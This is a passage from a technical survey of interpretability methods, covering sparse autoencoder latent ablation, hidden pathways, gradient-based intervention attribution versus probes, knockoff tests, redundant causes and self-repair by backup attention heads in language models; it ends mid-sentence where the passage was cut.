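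The largest differences so far come from SAE latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs on each of ten language models, changing only the random seed. They ranked the latents in each SAE by how much setting each one to zero raised the model's prediction loss. For each of the top 50, they looked for a match in another SAE, meaning a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. In GPT-2, only 5.5% of the top 50 had a match, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary, although one would expect the most important latents to recur most reliably.

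The cause is a few extremely large values, called massive activations, that many models produce in a few dimensions at a few tokens. They can be so large that a single direction, the first principal component, accounts for over 90% of the variance in the activations. An SAE can reconstruct this direction with one latent, but it can also combine several latents that each point partly along it, as long as their components in other directions cancel. Each SAE learns a different combination.

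Such latents are strongly correlated, and removing one of them does unusual damage. Suppose the activation is a·v, where v is the dominant direction, and two latents reconstruct it together. Their directions are

d₁ = cos θ·v + sin θ·u and d₂ = cos θ·v − sin θ·u,

where u is perpendicular to v. Each latent has an activation of a/(2 cos θ), so the parts along u cancel. Removing both latents leaves a squared error of a². Removing only one leaves a²/(4 cos²θ), which is 6.25a² if cos θ = 0.2. Most of that error lies along u, where the original activation had nothing.

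Delisle and Tan checked that this happens in real models. For each top latent, they removed only the part of its contribution outside the dominant direction. In four strongly affected models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole contribution, so the high scores came mainly from broken cancellation.

They then repeated the ranking with other replacements. Ordinary resampling draws from all of a latent's values, including zeros. Support-preserving resampling leaves the latent at zero wherever it was zero and otherwise draws from its positive values. The table gives the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another SAE.

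| Model | Zero | Mean | Ordinary resampling | Support-preserving resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 83.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 39.5% | 8.0% | 96.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 92.5% |

These percentages measure agreement between SAEs, but they also put a limit on the overlap between rankings. In GPT-2, at most 5.5% of the latents on the zero-ablation list have a match, and only 17% of those on the support-preserving list lack one. The two lists for the same SAE can therefore share at most 11 of their 50 latents. In Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, the choice of replacement made little difference to agreement. Delisle and Tan resampled only some latents for the four larger models in the table, so those figures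 are less complete than GPT-2's.

Support-preserving resampling probably helps because the latents that cancel one another all stay on. But it tests only whether the exact strength of an active latent matters. A latent that always has the same value when active would score 0, even if the model depended on its presence. Better agreement between SAEs does not show that a ranking has found the latents that matter for behavior.

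Delisle and Tan tested this more directly with steering. They took the zero-ablation ranking, removed latents aligned with the dominant direction, chose five of the new top 50, and patched them to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". The success rate rose from 0% to 9% in GPT-2 and to 32% in Pythia-1.4B. In Gemma-2-2B, it was about 65% with either ranking.

### What an unnatural state can still show

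One reply is that researchers often learn how a machine works by putting it in states it would not otherwise enter. If setting X₂ to an extreme value leaves refusal unchanged, that is good evidence that nothing downstream uses X₂, even if the state is unnatural. Grant and colleagues partly agree. They measured three common kinds of intervention and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. They consider this shift harmless when it doesn't affect later layers, but harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

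They construct a small network in which this happens. Three units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input raises its score from 0 to 0.5, which a natural class A input also reaches. The whole increase comes from the third unit, though the intervention appears to confirm that the direction carries the class. This doesn't matter if a developer only wants to know whether an edit changes the output, but it does if the developer concludes that the model normally works this way.

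In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how well researchers could notice the problem. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models' tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so behavior was unchanged. Switching them off showed which interventions had relied on them.

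Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying them, where 0.5 is chance. These interventions were typically closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

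The problem was worse when the intervention was found by searching for one that worked. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that swapping the activation along it changes the answer as intended. On the pronoun task, when planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied on those pathways. On the verb task, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%, depending on the model and the type of pathway.

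The results for unmodified models are more encouraging. Liu and Chen reran successful interventions while holding later neurons within the range they have on natural prompts with the same answer. For standard methods, including activation patching and ordinary DAS, this weakened the effect by more than a typical natural margin between the two answers in at most 0.8% of successes. The exception was DAS in Qwen2.5-7B when they barred it from the most important directions. In that case, about 30% of its successes on the verb task weakened by more than that margin.

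This supports the reply for standard interventions on simple grammatical choices, but the test rarely detects unusual combinations of in-range values. It caught 80% to 94% of the successes that relied on planted pathways with out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range. Resampling one of two correlated features creates this second kind of state at the point of the edit, because each value is ordinary but ordinary prompts rarely produce the combination.

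## Features that accompany a behavior and features that change it

Ablation requires a separate run of the model for every latent and every prompt, and some SAEs have more than 100,000 latents, so researchers usually test only some of them. They record activations on ordinary prompts, rank the latents by how closely each accompanies the behavior, and intervene only on those near the top. The ranking may use a latent's correlation with the behavior, the difference between its average activation with and without the behavior, or its weight in a probe. In version A of the running example, a ranking by correlation would put X₂ near the top because its correlation with refusal is 0.9, even though changing X₂ has no effect.

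### Intervention attribution

Gradients offer a cheaper way to estimate what an edit would do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* argues that researchers who plan to intervene on latents should choose them by their *intervention attribution*:

α = E[ Δ(h)ᵀ∇F(h) ].

Here h contains one layer's activations at all the tokens of a prompt, F(h) is the output that the later layers compute from them, and Δ(h) is the edit. The gradient ∇F(h) gives how fast the output changes with each activation. Multiplying it by the edit gives the change in output that would follow if F were linear, and E averages this over prompts. In steering, Δ is a fixed multiple of the latent's decoder direction dⱼ. In zero ablation, Δ is −fⱼdⱼ, so its size depends on how active the latent is on each prompt.

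This calculation is called attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023 as a fast approximation to activation patching. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for a prompt. The researcher can then multiply that gradient by the edit for each latent in the dictionary without running the model again.

Because the gradient includes effects through all later layers, the attribution approximates a total effect. If an experimenter raises X₂ by 1 at a layer before the one where version B computes X₁, the attribution for that edit is 0 in version A and 0.9 in version B, which are the correct total effects.

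The approximation can fail for large edits. If Y = X₁², setting X₁ to 0 lowers the output by X₁², which is 1 on average. The gradient is 2X₁, so the edit's average attribution is −2, twice the real effect.

### What recorded activations leave open

Identical features show why recorded activations and outputs do not generally determine α. If X₁ and X₂ are equal on every prompt, the formulas

Y = X₁ and Y = X₁ + t(X₁ − X₂)

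give the same output for any number t, but raising X₁ alone by 1 changes the output by 1 + t under the second formula. The data are therefore compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

The paper's general proof is similar. Let V contain every direction that an analyst can build by combining differences between recorded activations. Let ū be the average edit, x₁ one of the recorded activations, and ζ a vector perpendicular to V. The function

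F_ζ(h) = F(h) + ζᵀ(h − x₁)

has the same value as F at every recorded point, but its attribution is α + ūᵀζ. If ū lies even partly outside V, some choice of ζ gives any attribution one likes. Correlations, probe weights and DFI scores depend only on the recorded data, so they are the same for all of these functions.

In the paper's experiments, typically more than 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside V. This figure partly reflects the design, because the analysis compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and the differences among eleven points span at most ten directions. A larger collection of text would cover more of the space, but a simple score can be wrong even when the recorded activations cover every direction. In version A, for example, X₁ and X₂ vary separately to some extent, but a regression on X₂ alone gives it a coefficient of 0.9.

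### Three reasons a probe and an edit disagree

To compare a probe with an intervention, the paper converts the probe into a prediction about the edit. Suppose a linear regression of the output on some measurement of a latent has the coefficient β. The *probe-implied change*, ρ, is β times the average amount by which the edit changes that measurement. The gap between this prediction and the attribution has exactly three parts:

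ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance.

The paper gives a small example of each, and the table adds the change that the full edit would really produce.

| Activation | Output | Edit | ρ | α | Real average change | Part responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Stein residual |
| (X, X) | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first coordinate | 1 | 0 | 0 | Omitted-variable term |
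| x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Edit-gradient covariance |

A probe fits a line across prompts, while the gradient measures the slope at each prompt. The two slopes can differ when the output is curved, and the *Stein residual* is the difference. For example, if the output is x³ and x is either −1 or 1, the fitted line has a slope of 1, but the gradient is 3 at both points. The residual is zero if the output is linear or the activations follow a normal distribution. SAE activations are far from normal because most of them are zero.

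The *omitted-variable term* arises when an edit changes different activations from those that vary with the probe's measurement. In the example with two identical coordinates, the network uses only the second, but a probe fitted to the first predicts the output perfectly, with a coefficient of 1, because the two always change together on real prompts. Raising only the first coordinate by 1 leaves the output unchanged, although the coefficient predicts an increase of 1. In version A, the corresponding term for X₂ is 0.9. The same error occurs when an edit changes a latent at tokens that the probe ignores.

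The *edit-gradient covariance* arises when the size of the edit and the sensitivity of the output vary together. It is zero for steering, which adds the same amount on every prompt, but not necessarily for ablation, which removes more where the latent is more active. Suppose a latent x is 0 on one prompt and 2 on another, and the output is x²/4. The slope is 0 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. Ablation sets x to 0, so it changes x only on the second prompt. The average of edit times slope is −1, while the average edit times the average slope is only −0.5.

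In this last example, the probe correctly predicts the real change and the attribution is off by a factor of two. The formula describes the gap between the probe and the *first-order* effect of an edit, so the effect of a large ablation still needs a direct test.

### Predictions against real edits

The experiments used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. Eleven tasks covered facts such as capitals and birthplaces, antonyms, the last letters of words, copying patterns from the prompt, and arithmetic. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. The researchers used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and another 1,755 to measure effects. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because otherwise the probes would mostly have picked up differences in answer and length.

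They chose most of the latents with DFI, which spreads credit over correlated features. They averaged each latent's activation over the prompt's tokens, fitted a linear regression of the output on the 329 to 679 latents that fired at suitable rates, and used DFI's three steps to turn the fit into scores. After a significance test, between 24 and 481 latent-task pairs remained per model.

| Model | Typical attribution as a share of the probe coefficient | Correct sign for ablation, gradient | Correct sign for ablation, probe | Correlation with real ablation effects, gradient | Correlation with real ablation effects, probe |
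|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe coefficients were typically 20 to 35 times larger than the first-order effects of steering. Random error in the coefficients could produce some of this gap. To check, the researchers simulated what they would have seen if every true coefficient had equaled the attribution. The typical ratio of attribution to coefficient was between 7% and 23%, and it was never as low as the observed ratio in 20,000 simulations. The evidence for individual latents is weaker, since the tests detected a gap for only 227 of 756.

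For small steering steps, the attributions matched the real effects almost perfectly. This mainly confirms that the gradients are correct, because a gradient by definition describes the effect of a tiny step. Larger steps are a better test. When the step was as large as the latent's highest recorded activation, the real effect differed from the attribution by more than half for 4% to 24% of the latents chosen by DFI. At five times that step size, the share rose to between 65% and 74%.

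In the ablations, gradients nearly always predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the output, but they predicted the size of the change less accurately for the two Gemma models. The probes did worse than chance because they measured each latent only at the last token, where many latents never fire. The probes predicted no change for these latents, which counted as a wrong sign.

A probe that uses all the tokens avoids most of this problem. Almost none of the probes fitted this way missed the edit entirely, but 16% to 54% of their predictions still had the opposite sign from the attribution, and the predicted changes were typically 3 to 18 times too large. The choice of token therefore accounts for much of the 17% to 35% figure, but not for the exaggerated size of the predictions.

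### Does attribution choose better latents?

The paper illustrates the difference with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. DFI selected 39 latents for this kind of question. Removing the one it ranked first raised the probability only to 0.353, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first removal altered the activations four times as much. In units of the output's standard deviation, the gradients predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

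Removing the 23rd-ranked latent had much smaller effects on similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy. The researchers also chose the example after seeing the overall results. Their rule required attribution to do better than DFI on the task, and only this task qualified. The example therefore shows that such cases exist, but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

A broader comparison removed sets of up to ten latents in 28 combinations of model and task. The researchers chose the sets by several rules and measured the average change in output on prompts that they had not used to compute the attributions. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 cases. They had larger effects than the DFI sets in 23 cases, and larger average effects in three of the four models. In the fourth, Gemma-2-2B, the DFI sets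 had the larger average effect, by 0.21 standard deviations. The average advantage of attribution over DFI was 0.49 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 1.44, so the experiment does not establish that attribution is a better rule than DFI.

The comparison also favored attribution in one respect. The attribution rule searched for the set of latents with the largest combined effect, so it tended to choose latents that all push the output in the same direction. The other rules ranked latents by the strength of their association, whether positive or negative, so their sets could include latents with opposite effects, which partly cancel when removed together.

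Averaging over prompts can also hide such opposite effects within a single latent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed one latent at a time from many prompts in Gemma-2-2B and recorded the changes in the logits. The changes from removing a given latent rarely pointed in one consistent direction across prompts. The effects of latents associated with facts, such as which country a city is in, more often followed a pattern, though usually one with several directions. Latents associated with operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, mostly had scattered effects, presumably because the word to copy differs from prompt to prompt. Such a latent could be important on every prompt and still have an average effect near zero on any particular word.

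### The latents behind a truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked a related question about a probe that already existed. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False". A probe direction w at layer 20 distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly. An SAE splits the probe's output into contributions from individual latents:

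wᵀh ≈ Σ fᵢ(wᵀdᵢ).

The researchers ranked the latents by the size of wᵀdᵢ, which measures how closely a latent's direction aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to fᵢ. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

They then removed groups of latents and counted how often the answer changed. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers with 16 latents and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of latents that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random latents changed 1%. The difference was smaller when the researchers chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared latents then changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing the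 probe-only ones changed 8.5%.

They also compared several ways of choosing 16 latents.

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe, counting activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

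The 5.4% for the largest gradients does not contradict the success of gradients in the previous experiments, because this ranking used the gradient alone, while the attribution of an ablation multiplies the gradient by the latent's activation. A latent with a large gradient can be inactive on nearly every prompt, and removing it then changes nothing. Ranking by alignment with the probe has the same weakness, but the probe was a good guide to which latents mattered once the researchers took activation into account.

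The probe direction itself also affected behavior. Removing it entirely changed 18.1% of the answers, hardly more than removing the 16 latents that contributed most to the probe's output. Tiwari and colleagues therefore show that alignment alone is a poor way to find the latents responsible, not that the truth probe was irrelevant to the model's behavior. Removing latents also did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The latents apparently supported answering "True", whether or not that was correct. All of these results come from one task and one SAE at one layer of one model.

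### Knockoffs as a control group

None of these rankings gives a cutoff between latents that matter and latents that don't. With thousands of candidates, some will correlate with the behavior by chance, and others because they are correlated with a latent that matters. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a method called Model-X knockoffs that deals with both problems. Like LOCO, it tests what a feature adds to all the others. A feature is *null* if Y is independent of it given the other features, as X₂ is in both versions of the running example.

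The method has four steps:

1. Generate a synthetic copy, or knockoff, of every feature without using Y. The copies must mimic the originals so well that exchanging any features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts Y from the originals and the copies together.
3. Subtract the importance of each copy from that of its original to get a score Wⱼ. For a null feature, Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative, because the original has no advantage over the copy.
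4. Choose a threshold t and keep the features with Wⱼ ≥ t. The number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t estimates how many null features got through by luck. The analyst uses the lowest t at which this number plus one is at most a chosen share q of the features kept.

If the copies are correct, this limits the false discovery rate to q, meaning that across many data sets, an average of at most a share q of the selected features would be null. The share in any single analysis can be higher. The guarantee holds for any relationship between Y and the features, and for any importance measure.

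*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to SAE latents in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from movie reviews, and Y was whether the review was positive. From the 32,768 latents at one layer, Enkhbayar took the 512 with the highest average activation, generated a copy of each, and fitted a logistic regression to all 1,024 variables. With q set to 10%, the method selected 129 latents. The rule in step 4 implies that at most 11 latents had equally strong negative scores.

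Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no signal relevant to the task. The guarantee does not support this, because it limits false discoveries but not missed ones. Knockoffs can miss many relevant features when the features are strongly correlated. In the running example, if both features are to differ from their copies by the same amount, each must have a correlation of at least 0.8 with its copy, which leaves little difference for the test to detect. At that limit, the copies X̃₁ and X̃₂ also satisfy

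X₁ = X₂ + X̃₂ − X̃₁.

A model can therefore predict Y perfectly without using X₁, and then the copy of X₁ looks more important than X₁. Spector and Janson (*Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability*, 2020) prove that this kind of reconstruction can leave the standard method powerless even in simple linear models, and they propose copies that make reconstruction harder. Enkhbayar instead used the same kind of copies as in this example. With these copies, the most redundant group of latents limits how much any copy can differ from its original.

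Exact redundancy makes attribution even harder. If X₁ and X₂ are always equal, both are null, so even a perfect knockoff test would have no basis for selecting either one.

### What SAE latents do to the guarantee

The guarantee requires the analyst to know the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar treated the latents as normally distributed and estimated their covariances from the data, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the highest-scoring latents was active on only 5% of the sentences, while a normally distributed copy would be nonzero on all of them and often negative. A model could use such differences between originals and copies, so null latents may no longer be equally likely to have positive or negative scores.

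Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, prove that the false discovery rate rises in proportion to the error in estimating how each feature depends on the others. Small errors therefore raise the rate only slightly, and the actual increase may be well below their worst-case bound. However, they point to examples with heavy-tailed data in which copies that match only the means and covariances fail to control the rate. Enkhbayar did not measure how far the SAE data depart from a normal distribution, so the actual false discovery rate is unknown.

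The guarantee also depends on the list of candidates. Choosing the 512 most active latents does not bias the test, because the choice did not use the sentiment labels. But the test measures only whether a latent adds information beyond the other 511, so some latents may be selected only because they correlate with one of the more than 32,000 that the analysis left out.

Even a perfect test would not show what the model does with a latent. In this study, Y was the sentiment of the review, not the model's output, so the selected latents carry information about the text that the model may never use. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the results do not establish causal importance and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

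Using the model's own output as Y would help, but would not remove the problem. Like LOCO, a perfect knockoff test that includes both X₁ and X₂ would miss the effect of X₂ in version B. If the candidate list omitted X₁, the test should select X₂ in both versions, even though changing X₂ does nothing in version A.

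## Redundant and backup causes

Editing one feature at a time can miss a cause completely. The earlier model refuses (Y = 1) when a request asks for malware (A) or contains a threat (B), which makes it an OR gate, Y = A or B. If a request does both, removing either feature alone leaves Y at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Single ablations therefore assign no credit to either feature, while the Shapley value assigns them equal credit.

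### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers call an effect *overdetermined* when it has several causes, each sufficient without the others. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and hit it at the same moment. In *preemption*, each cause would also have been sufficient, but one acts and prevents the other from acting. For example, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's can reach it. The usual test for a cause, whether the effect would have happened without it, fails in both cases.

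Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research has inherited this problem, because ablation and activation patching usually apply that test to one component at a time. Suppose two neurons can each push a third almost to its maximum. Together they push it only slightly further, so removing either one has little effect, and a search for the circuit may discard both. Measuring effects on a continuous scale is of limited help, because researchers usually keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold.

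Mueller writes that in cases of preemption, ablation would find the cause that acts but not the backup it preempts. This is true only if the backup would not fully reproduce the effect. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks a bottle, and Billy's rock would certainly have broken it if hers hadn't. The bottle then breaks even if Suzy's throw is prevented, so ablation would miss her throw too.

Mueller recommends activating components as well as removing them. If switching on A alone makes the model refuse a harmless request, then A is sufficient for refusal, as happens here. Varying the prompts also helps, since some requests ask for malware without making a threat. Testing sets of components is the most thorough remedy, but the number of sets doubles with each added component, so Mueller suggests building up a set step by step.

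Preemption also has a more specific remedy, from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) illustrates it with Alice, who has bad credit. A lender turns her down because she is a woman, without checking her credit. If Alice were a man, the lender would have checked her credit and still turned her down, so by the usual test her gender made no difference. Halpern's test holds some facts as they actually were, in this case that no credit check failed. Then a man would have received the loan, so gender counts as a cause. In a network, the equivalent is to hold a backup component at its normal value while removing the component it would replace. This doesn't help with the OR gate, because holding B at its actual value of 1 keeps Y at 1 whatever happens to A.

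It is unclear how often language models contain such causes. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical defense of interpretability, describes causal redundancy as ubiquitous in neural networks. Mueller agrees that redundancy is common but notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects often add up, in which case each has a measurable effect. Consistent with this, Ma, Mei and Sala found that the separate effects of SAE latents explain most of the variation in simple behaviors. However, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained models from three families and found that more than one group can be sufficient for the same answer.

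Additive effects can look like an OR gate when a researcher records only the model's decision. Suppose the model refuses whenever a score is positive, and the score is −1 plus 3 for each of two active features. With both active the score is 5, and removing either one leaves 2, so the model still refuses. On a prompt where neither is active, patching in either one raises the score from −1 to 2, so the model refuses. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves for additive models of this kind that every single-component patch can flip a decision that no single-component ablation flips, even though no component compensates for the loss of another. A patch measures how much a component's contribution differs between two prompts, while an ablation measures the size of its contribution on one prompt. In this example, recording the score instead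 of the decision would show that each feature adds 3.

### Redundancy without correlation

Redundancy and correlation can both produce a score of 0 for a feature that matters, but for different reasons. In the table, A and B are each active on half the prompts. The LOCO score is an average over all prompts, and the last two columns show how much Y falls on a prompt where both features are active.

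| Model | Correlation of A and B | LOCO score of A | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A, and B is an unused copy of A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = A or B, with A and B independent | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = A or B, with A and B always equal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When B is an unused copy of A, LOCO misses A because B predicts the output equally well, but a single ablation detects A. When A and B are independent causes, ablating A has no effect on prompts where B is also active, but it lowers Y by 1 on the quarter of prompts where A is active alone. If the two causes are always equal, no ordinary prompt activates one without the other, so neither LOCO nor a single ablation detects A.

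*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) examines this last case. A researcher tests a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the output survives. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B. The researcher can distinguish the three circuits by also requiring them to predict what happens when each component is removed on its own. A circuit with only A implies that removing A stops the output, and a circuit with only B implies the same about B. In the real model, the output survives either removal, so only the circuit with both components predicts both results. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged can therefore rule out a proposed explanation. The paper adds that in larger networks, where redundancy may depend on the context, finding a set of interventions that settles the question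 is an open problem.

### Interactions between components

A researcher can also measure redundancy directly, as an interaction. For two components, the interaction is

I(A, B) = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B.

In the OR gate this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. It is 0 when the two contributions add up. *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris) defines a more general version that replaces components with values from other inputs. The interaction is then what remains of the output after subtracting the average output and each component's separate contribution. For an output x·y, it equals (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) minus the covariance of x and y, where x̄ and ȳ are averages, so correlation between the components affects this score too.

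Anyone who reports only the separate effects of components assumes that their interactions are zero. Measuring every interaction is impractical, since even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, before counting larger groups. A quicker check is to ablate a group together and compare the effect with the sum of the effects of ablating each component alone. A difference means that some components in the group interact, but doesn't identify which ones. If there is no difference, the interactions may be absent or may cancel out.

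### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known case of apparent preemption in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the apple. *Name mover heads* copy the correct name to the output. *Negative name movers* make that name less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. *Backup name movers* do not normally copy the name, but they start to when researchers disable the name mover heads.

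McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which they describe in *The Hydra Effect*. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts and compared each layer's direct effect on the most likely token's logit with the total change in that logit. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier work on backup heads had suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, might cause them, but this model was trained without dropout.

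Researchers call this partial survival of a behavior *self-repair*. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. For example, if removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They ablated individual heads on general text in several model families and found self-repair in all of them, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that the model sometimes did better without the head.

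Rushing and Nanda identified two contributors to self-repair. One is layer normalization, in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. This offset about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat that figure as only a rough guide. The other is *anti-erasure*. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neuron has stopped opposing the head, which looks like compensation for the head's loss. A few neurons did much of this, but they differed from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

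They also observed that the backup name movers copy names on ordinary text outside the original task, so "backup" describes their role only on one kind of sentence.

### Conditional co-ablation

If a component matters only when another is missing, a researcher has to remove the other one first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this into a search method. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the name movers, and scores every other component u:

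1. Remove u alone and measure the size of the change in the output, E(u).
2. Restore u and remove S. This gives a new baseline.
3. Remove u as well and measure the size of the change from the new baseline, E(u | S).
4. Compute the score, E(u | S) − E(u).

The size of a change is the average squared difference in the logits, weighted by the model's normal output probabilities. In the OR gate, with A as the primary set, removing B changes nothing while A is present but changes the output fully once A is gone, so B gets a high score. An irrelevant component has no effect with or without A and scores 0.

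The paper proves that scores computed from a component's own behavior in the intact model can't always make this distinction. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing, and let the output be q + (1 − q)b, where b is the backup's activation. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is. The backup then has no ablation effect and a gradient of zero, like a component with no connection to the output. The two can also have the same activation, and their effects on the output differ only when q is 0.

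The change in u's effect after removing S also equals the sum of all interactions between u and the members of S. If S has three members, the sum has seven terms: three for pairs, three for groups of three, and one for all four components. The method measures only the total, so it can't show which members of S the component replaces, and terms with opposite signs can cancel.

The main test used the name task in GPT-2 small and measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, as the table shows.

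| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The researchers then ranked the 141 remaining heads with an AUC of 0.941, meaning a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. On the intact model, the best standard attribution method, which uses gradients, reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so comparing the model before and after the removal improves the ranking. As a control, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the output change. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUC of 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads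 are missing and not just on how badly the model is disturbed.

Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight known backups were among the first eight heads, and six were among the first 20. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.93, without removing anything. This is consistent with the proof, which covers scores based on each component separately.

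To test whether the backups sustain the behavior, the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at their normal outputs, as Halpern's test would require. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Holding the method's own top eight heads fixed lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, although the random-heads figure varied widely. The selected heads therefore contribute to the repair, but the eight known backups do not fully explain it. In the table, the direct contribution of those eight backups rises by 1.11, and that of the 133 other heads by 1.17. The 133 include the negative name movers, which would account for some of the rise if they suppress the answer less once the name movers are gone.

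Evidence beyond this task is weaker. The score agreed in direction with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random ones. The method also needs a primary set to start from, so it can extend a known circuit but not find the primary set itself.

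### The dose account

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that an apparent backup is a later component with a fixed response to the primary one, and that it is already responding in the intact model rather than switching on after the ablation. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that has been responding in proportion all along.

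Their experiment changes the primary signal gradually. For a pair of statements, one true and one false, let m be the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the two. The dose λ is 1 when the neuron has its normal value, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when it has the value from the opposite statement. At each dose, the researchers measure how much a later direction r contributes to the correct verdict, and fit a line:

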